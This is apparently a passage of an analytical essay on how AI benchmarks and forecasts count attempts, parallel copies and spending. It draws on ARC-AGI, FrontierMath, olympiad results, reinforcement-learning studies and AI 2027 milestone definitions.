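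In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to assuming any constant exponent λ, because even a λ of 0.5 implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that hires every available engineer and still cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has similar limits. Each training run contains steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and can combine their results.

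He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work together, such as better simulators or software for coordinating agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion in progress still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion is delayed. If it only keeps growing exponentially, automation may make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

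Trammell's and Naam's arguments both allow for a large one-off gain, since copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. Wang and colleagues also found that the point where gains level off depends on organisation, since separate teams of ten kept improving at sizes where a single team had begun to decline. Naam says that the data are limited and that better coordination methods could change his conclusion.

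### The experiment that would settle it

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show where additional agents start duplicating work. To find out whether a team can do something that one copy can't, researchers would also have to hold the total compute fixed and let the single copy run as long as it needs.

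Suppose each arrangement gets 50 million tokens per task. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would need about 12 days, while 100 copies would write half a million tokens each in under three hours. The researchers could compare five arrangements:

- one copy with a continuous text, summarised when it grows too long
- one copy at a time, with each new copy starting afresh from its predecessors' notes
- 100 isolated copies
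- ten separate teams of ten
- one team of 100

Every arrangement would need the same tools, the same feedback and a final test that none of them had seen. The tasks should include some on which agents can't measure their progress, since the largest gains so far come from tasks where they can. Around 30 runs of each arrangement would usually be enough to tell a 10% success rate from a 40% one.

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a small study of route planning, makes some of these comparisons. On a two-floor task, a team in which each agent saw only its own floor met both targets in 19 runs. The best of six independent attempts met both in 16 runs, and a single agent that saw both floors met both in 9. On an easier task, the team made more calls to the model than the single agent and cost about 40% more per run, so part of its advantage may come from extra compute.

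The arrangement with one copy at a time would be the most informative for capability thresholds. If it did as well as the teams while the continuous run fell behind, the benefit would come from fresh texts and shared notes, and a tester could reproduce it on a single machine, given enough time. If the continuous run eventually caught up as well, teams would only save time. If the teams succeeded where both kinds of single-copy run kept failing, a safety test would have to include teams, because a longer test of one copy would not reveal what they can do.

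## Whether success in many attempts foretells success in one

Someone who cares only about what one copy does in one attempt may still want to count a thousand attempts. If next year's models will usually succeed on the first attempt at tasks that today's models complete once in a thousand attempts, the thousand-attempt score gives a year's warning. But if most rare successes stay rare, a developer who acts on that score will prepare for reliable abilities that later models don't have.

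### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

The best-documented case began on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize published results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark the foundation runs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. On 100 private puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both cases, so the extra attempts probably account for the difference.

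The system that scored 87.5% had to choose among its own attempts, because ARC Prize's rules allow only two submitted answers per puzzle. Its score is therefore not a pass@1,024 score. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system chose.

ARC Prize estimates the cost of o3's test by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price of a comparable product, so the published figure has changed twice without a new test. Willison (2024) recorded the first figure, $6,677 for six attempts at each of 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which was about ten times as high. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the larger run rose from around $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of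 o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle at $60 per million tokens | $20 | $3,400 |
| Cost per puzzle at $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| Cost per puzzle at $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. Artificial Analysis (2026) dates the model's preview to 19 February 2026, so the lag was 14 months, and the cost per puzzle fell about 8,800-fold in that time. Human solvers cost ARC Prize about $5 per puzzle.

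Most of the lag had passed by November 2025. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 75% for $0.493 per puzzle, almost the score o3 needed six attempts to reach 11 months earlier. It also lists a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think at 87.5%, the same score as the 1,024-attempt run, at a presumed $44.26 per puzzle.

In this case, the score from many attempts was a good guide to what a cheap run would soon achieve, though it predicted only a little over half of the improvement. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 raised o3's score by 12 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored about 10 points higher than o3 had with 1,024 attempts.

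The case also compares models from two companies, so it doesn't show that training made o3's own rare successes common. Even the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and developers of later models may have trained them on many similar puzzles. Progress may be faster on a famous benchmark than on a task where nobody is trying to improve performance.

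### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, comes closer to a fair test because Epoch AI published estimates before the later results. As of October 2025, the best single run of any model had solved 29% of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the three easier tiers. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI asked how many problems current models could solve if they kept trying.

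| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the doubling before, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50% of the problems. As a check, it picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. GPT-5 solved none of them. Across all 127 runs Epoch AI had on file, from many models, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. It estimated that all of these models together would solve less than 70%, even with endless attempts.

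Single runs reached GPT-5's 32-run score about five months later. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% for one run of GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026. However, OpenAI's Pro products probably run several copies per request, so one run may already contain several attempts. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, one run of GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. The ordinary GPT-5.4 solved the same share over ten runs, counting a problem as solved if at least one run solved it.

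Nobody can say exactly when single runs passed the 57% and 70% marks, because Epoch AI changed the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed 5. In October, Epoch AI had assumed that at most 10% were faulty. A right answer fails on every attempt if the answer key is wrong, so errors in the test probably caused some of the apparent ceiling. Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 35% on the old Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one. A model that solves that much of the hardest tier has probably passed 70% on the easier ones too, which would put the lag at about eight months.

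Before January 2026, models had solved 13 of Tier 4's 48 private problems at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those 13, and 4 of the 35 that no model had solved. The model was therefore much more likely to solve a problem that had been solved before (85%) than one that hadn't (11%). GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 problems in its run, including 17 of the 18 that models had solved by then and one new one.

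These numbers support counting rare successes, but they exaggerate the contrast. Epoch AI later corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so the grader may have rejected correct answers to some of the problems "never solved". Old and new models are also both more likely to solve easier problems, so a mathematician's ranking by difficulty might have predicted the January result nearly as well without any runs.

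### How training makes rare successes common

Developers train models on mathematics and programming with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, each attempt in a group gets an "advantage",

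(r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, so training pushes hard towards the one success.

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore teach a model least. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a signal in only 0.8% of groups of eight, but in 64% of groups of 1,024. A rare success in a large test thus shows the developer that the model can produce successes that this kind of training could reinforce.

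Rare successes can quickly become common when a task has many steps. In a footnote, Epoch AI imagines a ten-step problem in which GPT-5 gets each step right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. But if the problem instead depends on a single insight that comes once in 1,000 attempts, making that insight 1.8 times as likely raises the success rate only to about 0.18%. Both problems start with the same pass@1,000, so that score doesn't show that the model is close to solving only the first one reliably.

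Some experiments suggest that the changes training makes can be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model and raised its pass@1 on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These replacements changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the untrained model start with "Alright", as the trained one did, recovered 35%.

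In another experiment, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, so those attempts would have given advance notice of each later success.

### The dispute over what training adds

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether success in many attempts always predicts success in one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base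 model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the success rate with one attempt on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts gradually fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find known solutions more reliably, without giving them new ones. If so, the base model's score over many attempts sets an upper limit on the trained model's score in one, though that limit may be far too high. The gap between the base model's score with 256 attempts (pass@256) and the trained model's score with one (pass@1) stayed above 40 points for all six training methods they tried, so a developer who used the first to forecast the second would have overestimated it by more than 40 points. Their evidence therefore supports using many-attempt results to identify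 problems the next model might solve in one attempt, but not to predict its score.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that the base models' lead at high numbers of attempts comes partly from right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser with 1,024 attempts has a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Six problems is a small sample, but they also found the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

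Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if a second model also rates its reasoning as correct. On this measure, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

The result depends on the second model detecting bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by changing one number in the middle of 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered copies. Two other judges did no better. The stricter score averaged 4.1 points below ordinary pass@k on newer models and 19.7 points below it on older ones. Wen and colleagues may still be right about lucky guesses, but their score is weak evidence that they are.

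A different reply is that the models Yue and colleagues studied had too little training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on a family of tasks it had never solved in any attempt, first giving partial credit for each test passed and then credit only for passing all of them. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then jumped, and the trained model solved nearly all the tasks. Cai and colleagues got a model past its old limit by showing it a few worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

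Results from November 2026 still conflict. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the earlier version never solved, and failed on only one that the earlier version had solved. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

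For a safety threshold, the 33 new problems matter more than the argument over whether training "really" teaches reasoning, because there was no sign in 256 attempts that the model would become able to solve them. Almost all of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so nobody outside the large laboratories knows how often this happens in the leading models.

### Waiting for prices to fall

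A thousand attempts can also become affordable without any improvement in the model. If the price of an attempt falls by a factor of r each year, a thousandfold cost disappears after

log 1,000 / log r

years. That is 3 years at a tenfold yearly fall and 4.3 years at a fivefold one.

Estimates of r vary widely, partly because they measure different prices. The price per token is what a user pays for a fixed length of text from a given model. The price of a level of performance is what a user pays to reach a given score with whichever model is cheapest at the time. This second price usually falls faster, because new models reach the score with fewer attempts or fewer tokens.

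On ARC-AGI-1, the price of scoring at least 87.5% fell about 8,800-fold in the 14 months between o3's 1,024-attempt run and Gemini 3.1 Pro's run. If Gemini's run counts as one attempt, needing fewer attempts cut the price by a factor of 1,024, and cheaper attempts cut it by a factor of only about 8.6. The price of an attempt thus fell roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, 1,024 attempts would have taken almost four years to become as cheap as one attempt was at the start.

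The price of scoring about 75% fell roughly 40-fold, 50-fold or 400-fold in 11 months, depending on which of ARC Prize's three prices for o3's tokens is right. Token prices alone don't show a clear trend either. They fell from about $600 per million tokens for o1-pro to $80 for o3-pro, but $80 is still more than the $60 that ARC Prize first assumed for o3. Newer models don't always cost much less. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Neon at about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly better results.

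A forecaster can combine gains from training with the fall in the price per attempt, but adding them to the fall in the price of performance would count them twice, because that fall already includes them. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, a success still costs 50 times as much as a single attempt, on average. The cost of a success would fall to today's price of one attempt in 1.7 years if the price per attempt fell tenfold a year, or in 2.4 years if it fell fivefold.

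A user who can afford a thousand attempts still needs a way to check which ones worked, so falling prices matter most for attackers who can test exploits in private.

### Where the forecast fails

Epoch AI limits its argument to tests where guessing would score close to zero. FrontierMath answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions, so a right answer usually means the model had at least part of the right idea. Training on a lucky answer to a multiple-choice question may teach the model that answer, but it won't help with the next question.

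The forecast is also less reliable where developers cannot check results automatically. A model may have one excellent research idea in a thousand, but if nobody can easily pick it out, training cannot reward it. Rare successes in programming, mathematics and hacking should therefore become common sooner than those in biology or research strategy. A developer can also decide not to train a model on a dangerous task, although training on similar harmless tasks may still make the model better at it.

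A model that fails a task in many attempts may still learn to do it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that mixing in easier problems let a model learn a hard task it had never solved in training. Success in many attempts may also be giving less advance warning of success in one, since AISI found that newer models gain less from splitting a budget into parallel attempts.

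### A record that would test it

The FrontierMath history mixes many models, budgets and versions of the test. A better record would follow one developer's models on a fixed set of perhaps 500 tasks with verified answers that nobody could train on. For each release, the tester would make up to 1,000 attempts per task and sort the tasks into those with no successes, 1 to 10, 11 to 100, and more than 100. The tester would then record how long it took for a later model to reach a pass@1 of at least 50% on each task, with the same tools, checker and token limit.

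The important comparison is between tasks with 1 to 10 successes in a thousand attempts and tasks with none that people find equally hard. If AI came to do 60% of the first group reliably within a year, but only 10% of the second, rare successes would be worth acting on. If the figures were 30% and 25%, most alarms based on rare successes would be false, and the tester would have learned almost nothing more from the thousand attempts than from a difficulty rating. The record should also include expert-graded tasks that have no automatic checker, because developers would find those hardest to train on.

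Testing each release with 500,000 attempts would cost $260,000 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52 per puzzle, and less if the tester stopped early on tasks that the model solves often. A task like AISI's network attack takes at least 30 million tokens per attempt, so 1,000 attempts at $1 per million tokens would cost at least $30,000. A laboratory could collect much of this data for free, because models already attempt each training problem many times during reinforcement learning, and the training process records which attempts succeed. These records would show how often a rare success early in training becomes common by the end, though the training problems could not replace the sealed test set.

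## How benchmarks and forecasts count attempts and copies

Anyone who writes a benchmark or a forecasting question has to decide how many tries a model gets and how much it may spend. Some writers set both limits, but others leave them open, and then people argue about what the result means.

### Two answers per puzzle

ARC Prize lets AI systems submit two answers to each of its grid puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) explained at the launch of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, that systems get two attempts because at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts. A second answer also helps with puzzles that have more than one reasonable interpretation.

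The claim that people can solve every ARC-AGI puzzle pools the successes of several people, much as pass@k pools several attempts, while an AI system gets one run. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved each one. On the private puzzles of the original benchmark, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every puzzle. A fair comparison would use the average person's score or pool several AI runs.

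ARC Prize's testing policy also limits spending. ARC Prize runs each model once and spends no more than $10,000 on the run, which allows $100 per puzzle on a set of 100. The 1,024-attempt run of OpenAI's o3 preview cost at least $3,400 per puzzle by any of ARC Prize's estimates, so it would cost at least 34 times the limit. The two-answer rule alone would not have excluded that run, because a system can make any number of attempts before it decides what to submit.

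ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle, at retail prices, beside the score. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. The higher score cost 11 times as much, though the two systems were tested on different private puzzles. A system that made fifty hidden attempts would also look expensive, but the cost wouldn't show whether the money went on one long attempt or many short ones.

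The score from a single run also depends partly on luck. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles, its score would typically vary by about 5 points up or down from run to run. The variation would be smaller if the model always solved some puzzles and never solved others. ARC Prize often tests the same model at several reasoning levels, so anyone who quotes only the best score is partly selecting for luck.

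### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, has long allowed repeated attempts. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each problem, and the contest's software grades them. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that a model trained from o1 scored 213 points in that year's contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. The model competed under the same conditions as the students, with ten hours for six problems.

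OpenAI also reported what the model would have scored under other rules. A comment on the blog of yummy, a user of the programming site Codeforces, lists the three results. Saengja's *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* adds the later result for o3.

| Model and rule | Points |
|---|---|
| Model trained from o1, 50 submissions chosen at random | 156 |
| Model trained from o1, 50 submissions chosen by a selection method | 213 |
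| Model trained from o1, up to 10,000 submissions | 362 |
| o3, 50 submissions | 396 |

With 10,000 submissions, the model trained from o1 scored above the gold-medal threshold. The same weights therefore produced either an average contestant's score or a gold medallist's, depending on the submission limit. A forecasting question about whether an AI could reach gold in the 2024 contest could have resolved either way that September if it didn't specify a limit.

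The system had already written thousands of candidate programs under the normal limit, but had to guess which 50 to submit. Under the higher limit it could submit them all and let the contest's grader find the best ones. Most of the 149 extra points therefore come from having a perfect checker, and 213 is the more realistic score for a programmer without one.

Students and computers also use the same limit of 50 submissions differently. A student has time to write only a handful of programs and mostly uses submissions to find mistakes in them, while a computer can treat the 50 submissions as separate guesses.

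OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reported in February 2025 that o3 reached gold without hand-written strategies for the contest. By then, an OpenAI model could reach gold with either 50 or 10,000 submissions, so the dispute over the limit would have mattered for about five months.

The submission limit does not restrict the number of copies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that OpenAI's 2025 entry, an ensemble of several models, placed sixth against 330 human contestants within the 50-submission limit. In a university contest the same year, another OpenAI ensemble solved 11 of 12 problems with its first answer and the hardest with its ninth, according to an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes. The best human team, which could also resubmit, solved 11. The ensemble would have only matched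 that total if just its first answers had counted.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark that sets its limits in money and time. It consists of 68 statements from the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, chose the statements for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof assistant Lean.

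To explain why they fixed the budget in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that "Successes are announced and failures are not." When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders usually don't know how many problems the model tried, how often or at what cost, so they can't calculate its success rate.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models on a benchmark of 68 problems. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also ran more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent program. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

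| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The five solutions took more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 per solved problem in the benchmark run. Each of the three additional solutions cost more than $300, so if Epoch AI had kept the $300 limit and counted all the attempts, these records would still show only two solved problems. The larger budgets mattered at least as much as the retries, although Astra might have worked more economically if it had known it had only $300.

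Astra disproved one of the three, problem 1, in the benchmark run itself, without a retry. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated the model's costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and did not count problem 1, because the disproof had cost $405. With a limit of $550, the same run would have scored 3 of 68.

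Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems, about three each. Three attempts are too few to rule out success on any one problem, but if all 56 had the same success rate, that rate would almost certainly be below 2%.

Even here, one attempt can involve several copies, because the agent program lets the model hand parts of the work to subagents. Only the spending limit restricts the number of copies.

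Epoch AI's rules differ for its separate collection of open problems, where *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies four runs per problem with a million output tokens each. On the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems across the two, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It therefore solved 4 in both runs. Its score is 8% if a problem must be solved in both runs, 13% if the two runs are averaged, and 17% if solving it once is enough.

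The results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists official runs, Epoch's extra attempts and outside solutions separately. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 Erdős problems. Many of the outside solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### Milestones in forecasts

Forecasts have to define their terms more fully in advance than benchmarks do, because a forecaster can't rerun a test years later to clarify what a definition meant. The most detailed definition comes from the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might develop over the following years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that a company could run as "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers". The agents must, on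 average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and together they may use only 5% of the company's compute.

This definition specifies the number of copies, their speed and their cost, but not the number of attempts. An agent that fails often would still take longer on average, so retries reduce its measured speed. A remaining problem is that two of the three numbers depend on the company. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers, and 5% of its compute can run 20,000 agents at the required speed. The definition requires 30,000, so the company doesn't have a superhuman coder. If it dismissed half its engineers, it would need only 15,000 agents, and the same model on the same chips would qualify.

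In another part of the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and counted the best of several attempts as long as the model cost no more than a person. They left out one task because a model could too easily succeed by luck. They then estimated how much longer it would take before AI could work from a vague description without tests to check its results, partly by looking at how far RE-Bench scores fall without best-of-k. Jurkovic's median was 3 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's was 6, and a group of professional forecasters gave 18. Their forecasts therefore shift by several months depending on how useful repeated attempts are when nobody can check them.

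The same forecasters later moved to a looser milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of a project's human coders and match their productivity without AI. It may use 5% of the project's compute. The milestone doesn't fix the number or speed of copies, so a thousand fast copies or a million slow ones could qualify. Whether an AI qualifies also depends on the company's chips, as with the laboratories' thresholds for total effects.

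Leaving out speed is a significant change. One of the forecasters notes that, in the model, the gain in serial coding labour is roughly the square root of the gain in parallel labour. By that rule, making every worker 30 times as fast is worth as much as having 900 times as many workers. Under a definition based on total output, both count as the same achievement.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone more simply, as the point at which a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers than stop using AIs". This wording includes no number for copies, speed, compute or attempts. A reader objected that no company will face this choice, so nobody could use it to settle a dispute. In the discussion published by the AI Futures Project, one of the forecasters accepted the criticism but said the alternatives had all seemed worse. Another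 reader, in the comments on the update, asked what would happen if AI made development ten times as fast while some engineers remained indispensable. The company might then refuse to give up either its AI or its engineers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it had reached the milestone.

The forecasters disagree about the time horizon that the automated coder milestone requires. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is an 80% time horizon of 1 year on METR's measure, while Lifland's is 125 years. Lifland says most of the gap arises because Kokotajlo thinks a lower success rate is enough and because the two count a task's length differently when many people work on it in parallel. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's moves the forecast from October 2028 to December 2029.

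Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave more weight to "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Uplift is a total effect, so forecasters who use it don't have to decide how to count attempts, but it is hard to measure. In the simple version of the AI Futures Project's calculation, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, expects the amount above 1 to double every 5 months, and places the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If current uplift were really 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take almost four years. If it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's employees, it would take 13 months.

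| Milestone | Copies | Speed | Cost | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (2025) | 30 per human engineer | 30 times the best engineer | 5% of company compute | Open |
| Automated coder (2025) | Open | Open | 5% of project compute | Open |
| Automated coder (2026 short wording) | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (2025) | Enough for any 10% of US remote jobs | Open | 50% of US AI compute | Open |

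The last milestone in the table, also from the AI Futures Project, separates what a system can do from how many copies of it a country can run. The system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it doesn't have to do them all at once, since there may be too few chips for that many copies. It only has to be able to automate any 10% of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI compute. This avoids calling a system incapable just because chips are scarce, though an unchanged model could still reach the milestone because new data centres were built.

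A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In AI 2027, a "superhuman AI researcher" had to match a company's best researchers while being 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The later model drops the speed and number requirements. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. Anyone comparing this forecast with the one from 2025 has to allow for the easier target.

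Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires a single unified system for its question about the first general AI. That rules out a loose collection of specialist programs, such as the "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues describe. The requirement is less clear for a thousand copies of one model behind a single interface. The copies share their weights and act as one product, so a judge could call them one system, but another judge could call them a thousand cooperating systems.

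The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asks its panel whether most panellists will agree that AGI exists. A vote can settle cases that a written definition doesn't cover. But panellists who count the combined work of a million copies might say yes years before panellists who require one copy to do a whole job. The answer may therefore depend on who is on the panel.

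Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" describes the number of AI copies as well as their ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets his description as AI that could automate the great majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely, though perhaps without enough compute to do it all at once. It guesses that there would be enough copies to do a substantial fraction of this work, perhaps more than 25%. If a company had a model this capable but only enough chips to run a thousand copies, readers could disagree about whether it met Amodei's description, depending on whether they counted the number of copies.

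### Ten tasks and a 50% threshold

A small example shows how much the counting rule alone can change a result. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model's attempts are independent. The model solves three tasks 90% of the time, three 20% of the time and four 2% of the time. A safety framework or a forecasting question sets its threshold at a score of 50%.

| Rule | Score | Reaches 50%? |
|---|---|---|
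| All of 8 attempts succeed (pass^8) | 13% | No |
| 1 attempt | 34% | No |
| At least 1 of 2 | 42% | No |
| At least 1 of 4 | 51% | Yes |
| At least 1 of 10 | 64% | Yes |
| At least 1 of 100 | 95% | Yes |

The single-attempt score is the average of the ten success rates, (3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.02) / 10 = 0.338. The other rows apply the pass@k and pass^k formulas to each task before averaging. The model misses the threshold with two answers per task, as ARC Prize allows, and just reaches it with four runs, as in Epoch AI's collection of open problems.

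Going from 1 attempt to 10 mostly helps with the tasks that the model solves 20% of the time, and going from 10 to 100 mostly helps with the 2% tasks. Those last gains take many more attempts. A tester who stopped each task at its first success would need about 192 attempts on average to run the 100-attempt version, compared with 10 for a single attempt at each task, and about 90% of those 192 attempts would go to the four hardest tasks.

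With a checker that passed 5% of wrong answers, the score for 100 attempts would fall from 95% to 66%.

The rule also determines how much the next model has to improve to reach a given score. To reach 50% on a single attempt, a model would have to raise its success rate on the three middle tasks from 20% to 74%, if nothing else changed. Small improvements on those tasks would barely help it reach 50% on pass^8. Even a model that solved each of the ten tasks 90% of the time would score only 43%.

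### One threshold in four wordings

The table uses Epoch AI's records to compare four wordings of the vague threshold "AI can solve important open problems in mathematics", one for each of the four views. It assumes everyone agrees to use the 68 Erdős problems and a pass mark of 5%, which means four problems, and shows the result under each wording by the end of October 2026.

| What counts | Wording | Reached? |
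|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | A model solves at least four problems with one attempt at each | No, Astra solved 2, or 3 with a higher spending limit |
| Anything attempts can reach | A model solves at least four problems in any number of attempts | Yes, Astra solved 5 |
| A stated budget | A model solves at least four problems with at most three attempts and $1,000 in total for each | Unknown |
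| The work of all copies | All the AI systems that anyone runs solve at least four problems between them within three months | Yes |

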